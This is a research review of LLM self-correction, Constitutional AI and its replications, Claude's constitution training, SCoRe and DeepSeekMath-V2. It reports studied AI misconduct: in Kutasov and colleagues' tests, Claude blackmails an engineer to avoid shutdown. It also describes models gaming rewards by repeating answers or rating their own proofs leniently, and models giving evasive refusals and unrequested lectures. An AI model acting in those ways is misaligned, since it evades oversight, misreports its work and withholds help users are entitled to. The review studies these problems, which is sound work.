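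On open-ended tasks, revision can improve a model's results even when the model often repeats its earlier mistakes. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked models to write new trick questions for a test without copying existing ones. Every model's pass rate rose after it reflected on its attempt. Yet 85% of the 567 revision attempts repeated the same kind of failure as before, and a model could apparently state a rule against copying and then copy again.

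### Stronger and weaker models

A strong model has fewer errors to fix, and those errors may be harder for it to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three older models revise their wrong answers to 500 of the more complicated GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29.1%, while DeepSeek-Chat, which initially solved 94% of the problems, fixed only 16.7%. Li's explanation is that weaker models' errors are more often calculation slips, which are easy to fix, while stronger models' errors more often come from misreading the problem.

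That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and fixed five, which is compatible with a true recovery rate from 6% to 35%. The models also classified their own errors, so a model that misunderstood a problem might have misclassified its mistake. Li's correction test used only wrong answers, so it can't show whether revision would have raised or lowered overall accuracy.

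The share of right answers that a model spoils matters at least as much as the share of errors it fixes, and strong models can spoil very few. On the BBEH puzzles with short answers, Gemini 3 Pro fixed only 9% of its errors but spoiled just 0.5% of its right answers, so it gained 1.4 points from a start of 81%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fixed 24% of its errors and spoiled 25% of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose because it started at 38%, with more wrong answers to fix than right ones to spoil. From 81%, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 16 points.

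Small models often fail to fix their mistakes even with a lot of help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers showed it its own reasoning and the right answer, and asked it to write a hint that didn't give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4%. Longer hints went with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or irrelevant statements.

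Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't identify its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to identify it without the answer. But the test also requires the model to explain the mistake helpfully without revealing the solution, which ordinary revision doesn't require. A model could see what went wrong and still write a poor hint. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect much from asking small models to reflect on their errors.

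Small models also recover less often from errors in the middle of an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and let them continue. Success fell by an average of 78% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42% for larger ones. These averages exclude DeepSeek-R1, which recovered much more often than the other models.

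### Models that reason at length before answering

A reasoning model may check its work several times before the user sees an answer, so asking it to revise may mean asking it to repeat those checks. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this built-in checking in eight open reasoning models, using 3,427 attempts per model at problems from five mathematics tests. They had another model mark every candidate answer in the working, and treated everything after the first one as reflection.

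Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous candidate answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Stopping the reasoning early, after plausible candidate answers had appeared, reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%.

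Kang and colleagues' result is about checking a finished answer, the part of a reasoning model's checking that most resembles self-critique. A model may write pages of working before its first candidate answer and can catch many errors along the way, but their definition counts those corrections as part of the first try. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning models gain so little from all their checking.

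Asking a model to revise its answer further has mixed results. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied one round of Self-Refine to two reasoning models on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1.

Most of DeepSeek-R1's loss came from the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Its accuracy on the game fell from 84.7% to 52.0% because it changed about 45% of its right answers to wrong ones. This result counts against the idea that revision works when answers are easy to check, since a proposed solution takes a few seconds to verify. Part of the loss may be an artefact, though. A different revision method, which used a checklist, lowered o3-mini's accuracy on the same game from 86.7% to zero, and a failure that complete looks more like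 a problem with the format of the answers than with arithmetic.

Wan and colleagues got better results with their own method, in which the model first restates the problem as a general template, with its variables and constraints, and then solves it again using the template as a guide. Average accuracy rose to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1, and ordinary models gained much more. For these models, going back to the problem seems to have helped more than criticising the answer.

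In Zhang's tests of five open models derived from DeepSeek-R1, revision raised every model's score on the math benchmark GSM8K, by 1.6 to 6.5 points, and lowered every model's score on BoolQ, by up to 3.0 points. The GSM8K gains may partly come from completing unfinished first attempts. In Zhang's detailed records for another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first attempts on GSM8K reached a limit of 1,024 tokens before the reasoning was complete. If similar limits applied to the other five models, revision would have given them more room to reason, which is a different benefit from finding mistakes.

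### Repeating the revision

If one round of revision helps, a developer may be tempted to run several. When the recovery and harm rates stay constant from round to round, the formula gives accuracy after *t* rounds:

$$a_t=a^*+(1-r-h)^t\,(a_0-a^*)$$

Here *a*₀ is the initial accuracy and *a*\* is the break-even value, where accuracy eventually settles. If its first-round rates held, Llama 3.1 8B would go from 17% to 43% on GSM8K in the first round, reach about 55% in the second, and never pass 65%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this kind for how accuracy changes over many rounds.

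Constant rates are a strong assumption, because the first round tends to fix the easiest errors. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent gain from repeated rounds, whether models wrote out their answers or chose from a list. A model might fix one mistake in the first round and introduce another in the third. *RefineBench* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 got worse over successive rounds. It did much of its checking in the first round and far less in later rounds.

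### Predicting when to revise

If a developer could tell in advance which answers would improve with revision, the model could revise only those. Zhang tried to predict this by training simple classifiers on questions with known answers. For each new question, the classifier's output determined whether to request a revision, based only on information available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence and the length and format of its reply.

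This is harder than predicting which answers are wrong. A model may be unsure of an answer that it will still get wrong the second time, and it may be sure of a right answer that it will spoil if asked to reconsider. The results, given here as percentages of right answers, varied accordingly:

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
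| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |

The classifier turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2 for Qwen2.5 on BoolQ, but it rejected every useful change for Qwen3 Coder. The typical effect was much smaller. Across models, the median gain over the first answers was 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because some classifiers may have been tested on questions from their training data.

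A simpler approach is to measure the recovery and harm rates on a sample of questions with known answers, then use them to decide whether to revise all answers of that kind. Reitich's experiments suggest that the sample needs to resemble the real questions closely. In one, Mistral solved arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's solution. Rates measured on one set of problems predicted its accuracy on new problems with an average error of about 0.8 points when both sets had the same mix of difficulty. The average error was 7.1 points when the new problems were all equally difficult, and measuring the rates separately for each difficulty level cut it to 3.8.

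## How does critique and revision train a model to be harmless?

Revision works best when most first answers are bad, because there are few good ones to spoil. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) created that situation on purpose in *Constitutional AI*. They gave an Anthropic model requests meant to provoke harmful answers, had it criticise and rewrite its answers, and trained a new model on the rewritten versions. The new model gives answers like the rewritten ones straight away, so users never see a critique or wait for a second attempt.

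Anthropic already had a model trained on human ratings to be both helpful and harmless, but it often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving replies like "I can't answer that" for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. They wanted a model that would refuse such requests and explain its objections. They also wanted to replace tens of thousands of ratings, too many for anyone to read and summarise, with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

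### Turning a harmful answer into a training example

The process starts with a model trained on ratings of helpfulness alone, so it follows requests well but has had no training against harm. Bai and colleagues use the example of a person who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi:

1. The model agrees to help and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the harmful advice is made up).
2. Software adds a prewritten critique request, which asks for specific ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal.
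3. The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal.
4. Software adds a revision request, which tells the model to remove all content of those kinds.
5. The model rewrites its answer. It now advises strongly against the hacking, which would invade the neighbour's privacy and might land the person in legal trouble.
6. Software puts the revision in place of the first answer, draws a principle at random and goes back to step 2.

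After four rounds, each request has four revisions. The training data pairs the request with each revision and leaves out the first answer and all the critiques.

Each principle in this method is a pair of requests, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles. Many are general and similar to each other, but some have a narrow target, such as misogyny or content unsuitable for young children. The researchers chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought that a wider group of people should develop future ones. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples to the prompt.

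| Requests | Number | Training answers for each | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, written by people | 42,496 | 4 revisions | 169,984 |
| Harmful, written by a model | 140,335 | 4 revisions | 561,340 |
| Ordinary, written by people | 135,296 | 2 unrevised answers | 270,592 |

The 182,831 harmful requests therefore produced over 730,000 revisions. The unrevised answers came from the helpful model, and their purpose was to keep the new model helpful. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of this text. (They did not continue training the helpful model that had written it.)

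Crowdworkers found the resulting model more harmless than the helpful model but less harmless than Anthropic's earlier model, which had learned from human ratings of harm. They also found it less helpful than both.

### Learning from comparisons

The second stage replaces human ratings of harm with AI feedback. For each harmful request, the fine-tuned model writes two answers. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one, receives the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and a principle drawn from a second list of 16. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

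The feedback model chooses between two answers, labelled A and B, without writing a critique. Software takes the relative probability of the two labels, as Saunders and colleagues did with "Yes" and "No". If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the preference for A is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Keeping that number worked much better than recording only which answer the model preferred, probably because its probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Bai and colleagues collected one such comparison for each of the 182,831 harmful requests, added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture. They then used the preference model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

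In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between answers. The probabilities it gave were then nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Training on these led to more extreme answers, so the researchers limited every probability to between 40% and 60%.

In both versions, people still wrote the principles and the worked examples, and they rated helpfulness. Bai and colleagues removed only the human labels for harm.

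### How well it worked

Bai and colleagues measured the outcome with 10,274 human comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. They converted these into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players, in which a lead of *d* points means a chance of winning of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

They published the scores only as charts. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, gives approximate values:

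| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 120 | 110 |
| Human ratings of helpfulness and harm | 0 | 100 |
| Human ratings of helpfulness only | −50 | 145 |

A 120-point lead means crowdworkers would prefer the constitutional model's answers on harmlessness about two times out of three. On helpfulness, the constitutional model trailed the helpful-only model by 35 points, so it would lose about 55% of comparisons.

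The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model trained on human ratings of harm. Anthropic had collected those ratings by asking workers to choose the more harmless answer, which favoured evasive ones. For the new tests, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Part of the 120-point lead therefore reflects a change in what Anthropic wanted. The same amount of human labour, with the new instructions, might have produced a better model than the one in the table.

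Critique and revision alone, the first stage, did not make the model more harmless than training on human ratings of harm did, so the final lead depended on the comparisons in the second stage. Bai and colleagues describe the first stage mainly as preparation for the second. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model writes, so it has little to reward if the model almost never declines a harmful request. All their constitutional runs began with the first-stage model, so the experiments don't show how well the comparisons would have worked without critique and revision.

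### Whether the critiques were necessary

Like Saunders and colleagues, Bai and colleagues compared revisions written with and without a critique, using models of several sizes. They scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human judgements of harm. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models, critiques made no noticeable difference, although the scores with critiques were always very slightly higher.

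The researchers also read critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Some were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions still generally improved on the original answers.

In one of their examples, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store, and the model gives it. The first critique correctly says that the answer helps someone commit a crime, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this revision perfect, and the second revision hardly changes it. The third critique says the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the conversation doesn't mention children, and the model removes the word "illegal".

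The principle about children, drawn at random, probably prompted the fourth critique. Only the first round was useful in this example, which was typical, since the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Harmlessness scores kept rising over four rounds, but helpfulness scores fell, and Bai and colleagues warn that their preference model was less reliable at high scores.

A bad critique does so little damage here because the revision request is already an instruction to remove harmful content, which is most of what the model needs. The researchers chose prompts that tend to provoke such content, so the first answer usually contains some, and the model hardly has to notice anything itself. Asking a model to fix a presumed mistake is dangerous in mathematics, by contrast, because most first answers there are right.

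Harmful answers are also easy to fix. A model can replace advice on theft with advice against it without knowing more about the subject, whereas a model that learns its sum is wrong still has to work out the right total. Huang and colleagues allowed for this difference by limiting their negative conclusion about self-correction to reasoning.

Constitutional AI is weak evidence that models can find their own faults, because only the revision request, not the first prompt, asked the helpful model to avoid harm. Huang and colleagues found the same flaw in Self-Refine's writing task. The flaw doesn't matter much for training. Anthropic needed many better answers, and a second request was an easy way to get them.

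Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it find subtler harms. It is plausible that critiques help find subtler harms, since a general request to remove harmful content might miss them, but the researchers did not test this. It is harder to accept that critiques make the reasoning more transparent when so many of them were inaccurate. The fourth critique helps explain why the model dropped the word "illegal", but it mostly shows that a randomly chosen principle had misdirected the model.

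### Relevant principles

The number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to produce more varied answers and so help the second stage. Whether a principle suits the request may matter more. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a small experiment with Mistral 7B, tried choosing principles to fit the request. It did so after a case in which a revision seemed productive but was still harmful when read as an answer to the original request.

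In *Statutory AI* (2026), Delage, Canu and colleagues tested critique and revision on newer models without any training. One method was Anthropic's, with four rounds of critique and revision using random principles. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorted each request into a legal theme, such as fraud or discrimination. The model under test then criticised its answer against articles of criminal law on that theme and revised it once. GPT-5 judged whether the answers to 1,000 adversarial requests were harmful.

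| Model | First answer harmful | After four rounds, random principles | After one round, relevant law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Both methods removed most of the harmful answers, and one relevant round did better than four random ones in less than half the time. The law may not explain the whole difference, because the revision request in the legal version was also stricter. It ruled out anything that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context". Delage and colleagues didn't try direct revision with the same strict request, so their results don't show how much the critique contributed. They also used only adversarial requests, so their results don't show how often either method would spoil a good answer to an innocent question.

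### Lectures and stock phrases

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the preference model scores highly, including unwanted habits. When Bai and colleagues trained too long, their models became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock comforting phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, correctly rejected the idea, then told the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

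This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people (or here, a training process) aim at it directly. Reassurance probably improves the average answer to a distressed person. But if the preference model scores every answer slightly higher for including reassurance, training will add it to every answer.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Drawing from 16 principles, instead of using one throughout, also made the preference model more robust. But some lecturing remained even in the answers they selected to show how their model engages with sensitive questions. When a person asked whether one can trust Asians, the model soundly objected to the stereotype, then suggested considering therapy and said it hoped the person would become "an equal opportunity employer".

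### Small models

Critiques helped small models most in Anthropic's test, but small models also have the most trouble with the rest of the procedure. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Xue Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B, which is less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest model. Llama wrote the critiques and revisions, and the first stage used about 10,000 of them. GPT-4o then compared pairs of Llama's answers, and the second stage used 5,000 comparisons. Zhang used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate preference model.

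| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests) | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness of first reply, out of 10 | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness of second reply, out of 10 | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Average helpfulness | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Attacks succeeded much less often, but average helpfulness fell by 9.8%, mostly because of the second reply in each conversation. The model also collapsed into repetition. It would finish an answer, then repeatedly wish the user a great day with a smiley and offer more help. Zhang traced this to the training data, in which many of Llama's revisions contained repeated emojis. Fine-tuning also teaches a model features of the revisions that have nothing to do with harm.

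Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one run with messy data. *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a student project, trained a model of the same size on text that a stronger model had first cleaned, and training stayed stable.

Zhang's own example suggests that the method can also favor evasive answers, which Anthropic had designed it to avoid. A user asks which bank robbers were most effective, and Llama starts a list of historical figures with John Dillinger. The critique finds nothing offensive but objects that the question hints at admiration for criminals, and the revision replaces the history with a reminder that robbery is serious. In the second stage, GPT-4o prefers a reply that declines to give any information over one that at least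 discusses the subject. The principle had asked only for the less harmful answer, and few answers are less harmful than a refusal.

Using GPT-4o as the judge also makes it harder to credit Llama with the fall in successful attacks. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found that in popular open recipes, AI feedback helped almost entirely because the judge, such as GPT-4, was stronger than the model that wrote the example answers, such as GPT-3.5. Training directly on GPT-4's answers worked better than those recipes. The study covered instruction following in general, so the result may not carry over fully to harmlessness.

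An earlier replication went better. In Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), Mistral 7B Instruct wrote the revisions, and the company trained the basic version of Mistral 7B on them along with ordinary conversations. Helpfulness rose slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38 out of 10, perhaps because the model that wrote the data was already strong. The final model avoided undesirable content on all ten test requests, compared with five for a baseline. When the user added a well-known prompt for bypassing safeguards, the final model avoided such content on five requests and the baseline on one. Ten requests are far too few for a precise estimate, but the model showed no sign of collapse.

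Hugging Face also changed the revision requests so that the model would reject harmful requests with sarcasm or humour. The revisions took on that tone, but some failed to reject the request. When asked whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, the model mocked the idea, then recommended night because fewer people are around, before suggesting that the user reconsider.

Small models can fail at either the critique or the revision. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 failed mainly because their critiques missed the harm. Llama 3.1's critiques often identified it, but its revisions added warnings and left the harmful content in place. A version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best and removed all harmful content in several categories.

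A known weakness of revision is that models add warnings to harmful text without removing the harm. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) found that models asked to make their text less immoral tended to add new text and could not remove the toxic phrases. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that even informative outside feedback did not help much, because the models used it poorly. Anthropic's large model had less of this problem, since its first revisions usually removed most of the harm.

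### Constitutions in training today

Anthropic began training Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023, and its methods have changed a good deal since. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used it in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic published the full text, over 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026.

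Claude's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a narrow rule can have broad side effects. If Claude learned to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't help the person, it might generalise that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the user. The 2022 models' automatic reassurance and therapy advice looks like the sort of habit they want to avoid. Claude models also gave feedback on drafts of the constitution, so models have now criticised the principles as well as the answers.

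In *Claude's new constitution*, the announcement of the document, Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The responses and rankings correspond to what the two stages produced in 2022. But Anthropic does not describe a critique or revision step there, or explain how Claude arrives at the responses.

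*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop Claude from misbehaving when it acts on its own in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also contained careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

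Their most efficient data was less like the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Sonnet 4 wrote each example in several steps:

1. It drafted a difficult situation and a request for advice, based on a section of the constitution.
2. It reviewed the request and rewrote it to be more realistic.
3. It answered the request, with extra instructions that encouraged a response in line with the constitution.
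4. A new instance of the model reviewed the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Kutasov and colleagues then left out one step at a time and trained Sonnet 4 on the resulting data.

| Training data | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|
| None of this data | 22% |
| All steps | about 1% |
| Requests not rewritten | 2% |
| Answers not rewritten | 19% |

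Without the rewritten answers, the training achieved almost nothing. This is better evidence for revision than the 2022 experiment, because the model was already told to follow the constitution when it wrote its first answer. The benefit therefore can't come simply from the revision request mentioning the standard for the first time. The same model wrote, reviewed and learned from the answers, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger model.

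The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of critique from that of revision. Kutasov and colleagues removed both together, so rewriting without a critique might have worked equally well. They also didn't compare rewriting with choosing the best of several new answers. They suggest that newer models could probably write and improve an answer in one step, without a separate revision.

Kutasov and colleagues include an explicit critique in their method for writing documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and stories. A new instance of Claude receives the constitution and a draft, lists the problems it finds, and then writes an improved version. The researchers tell it to copy the draft unchanged if nothing needs fixing, which is a sensible precaution because models readily invent faults. Claude then scores the documents for consistency with the constitution, and the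 researchers use the scores to filter them. Training on these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, but the researchers don't report what the critiques contributed.

Other researchers have kept the constitution but changed or dropped the critique. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites a similar approach in the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers aligned it with principles based on Swiss constitutional values. *Open Character Training* (2025) trains models on their own written reflections about themselves, such as a diary entry or a letter to an earlier version. For *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote, rewrote and scored all the training text, and was given only the relevant section of the constitution when it wrote or rewrote a response.

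In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b answers questions with the constitution in its instructions and considers it while reasoning. There is no revision step. The researchers discard answers or reasoning that conflict with the constitution, then train the model on the rest with the constitution removed from its instructions. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each answer against the constitution and supplies the reward. Because a reasoning model can criticize itself before it answers, a separate critique may be less useful than it was in 2022.

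Kutasov and colleagues' findings shaped most of the changes to Claude's safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since. Claude's training therefore very likely still includes review and rewriting. But in these accounts Anthropic doesn't say what share of the training data is reviewed and rewritten, whether Claude writes out a critique before it rewrites an answer for a production model, or whether any of the original four rounds with random principles remains.

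## Can training make a model a better judge of its own work?

Unlike Constitutional AI, which trains a model to give better answers, other training methods reward a model for recognising which of its answers are bad. These methods work fairly well when something outside the model, such as a test program or a mathematician's score, determines which answers are right. They are much less reliable when the reward is the model's own verdict, because the model can then increase its reward by judging its answers more leniently.

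### Why copying corrections falls short

The obvious way to teach self-correction is by example. Developers ask a model for an answer and a revision, keep the cases in which the revision fixed a mistake, and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested the results on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. When requesting a revision, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error, but didn't ask for a separate critique.

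| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
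| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

(The recovery and harm rates follow from the published shares of problems that changed.)

Training on successful corrections alone raised the harm rate. Every example began with a wrong answer, so none showed the model when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right removed most of the harm, but the model also corrected wrong answers much less often, and in one case it stopped correcting them altogether.

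Imitation also teaches a model to correct the errors it made before training, but training changes which errors it makes. As training on the paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. The same happened with programs. After training on pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but revising its own programs lowered the trained model's score from 56.1% to 54.3%.

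### Rewarding improvement

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on answers it has just written. But Kumar and colleagues found that the simplest version, which rewards a correct second attempt, doesn't teach correction either. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn the full reward by writing its best answer first and then repeating it, which is roughly what their model learned to do.

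Their method, SCoRe, has two stages that make this shortcut less attractive. In the first, the model earns a reward for correct second attempts, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't gain much by improving the first attempt, so it has to learn to improve on it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out a penalty for drifting from a reference model, is

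$$R=r_1+r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of *α* above 1. With *α* = 2, for illustration, the rewards are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Under this formula, changing a right answer to a wrong one scores lower than getting both attempts wrong. The formula also gives a mistake followed by a correction a higher reward than two right answers, so a model could in principle learn to get the first attempt wrong in order to correct it. There is no sign that this happened, since accuracy on the first attempt rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

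On the 500 MATH problems, the trained model fixed 29 answers and spoiled seven, while the original model had fixed 23 and spoiled 79. Most of the improvement therefore came from spoiling fewer right answers. Training improved repair more on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where SCoRe raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's recovery rate from 17% to 32%. The trained model scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second.

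Most of the paper's main result for MATH, a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, comes from how badly the original model revised its answers. Revision lowered that model's accuracy by 11.2 points, a loss a user could have avoided by not asking for a revision, and raised the SCoRe model's accuracy by 4.4. A better comparison is with a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once, which scored 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher, but the model had to answer twice.

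Kumar and colleagues also compared two methods that each used 32 solutions per problem. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 answers, revising each once and then taking the most common raised it by 10.5. This is good evidence that the trained revisions helped more than the same number of extra independent answers would have.

SCoRe used known correct answers during training but not during testing, so its gains count as intrinsic self-correction. Its developers describe them as the first clearly positive gains of that kind. The models it trained are now obsolete, and reasoning models do much of their checking before they give a first answer. The paper matters today mainly because it explains why imitation fails and why rewarding only the final answer isn't enough.

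### A verifier for proofs

SCoRe needs a program that can mark an answer right or wrong. Such a program can check a number but not a proof written in ordinary language, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained to deal with these problems. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes first training a verifier, then using it to train a model that writes proofs.

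The verifier receives a problem and a proof, but no reference solution. It writes a summary of the faults it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). For training data, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If *s* is the mathematician's score and *s′* is the verifier's, the verifier earned

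$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

as long as its output had the right format.

This reward trains a verifier to notice that a proof is flawed, but not to describe the flaw correctly. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw in its fourth step. A verifier that gives the proof 0 earns the full reward even if it wrongly criticizes the second step instead.

To discourage invented faults, DeepSeek trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, on mathematicians' scores of the verifier's written analyses. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented faults earned little. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier itself supplied these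 ratings, and training a model on a judge's ratings tends to raise them. Independent ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

### Paying for honesty

With a verifier available, DeepSeek could reward a model for writing proofs that scored well. But when it asked the model to write a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. This is the leniency that Gemma and other models have shown towards their own answers. Shao and colleagues therefore made the model's assessment of its own proof part of the reward:

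$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,s+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gives its own proof, and *m* is the rating of the model's written self-analysis, using the same standard as the meta-verifier. *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has the required form. These are the highest rewards that the formula allows in six cases:

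| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't find a proof gets a higher reward if it says so. Fixing a flawed proof raises the reward further, because each improvement in the proof adds more than the whole reward for honesty. If honesty made up most of the reward, a model could score well by writing bad proofs and correctly rating them as bad.

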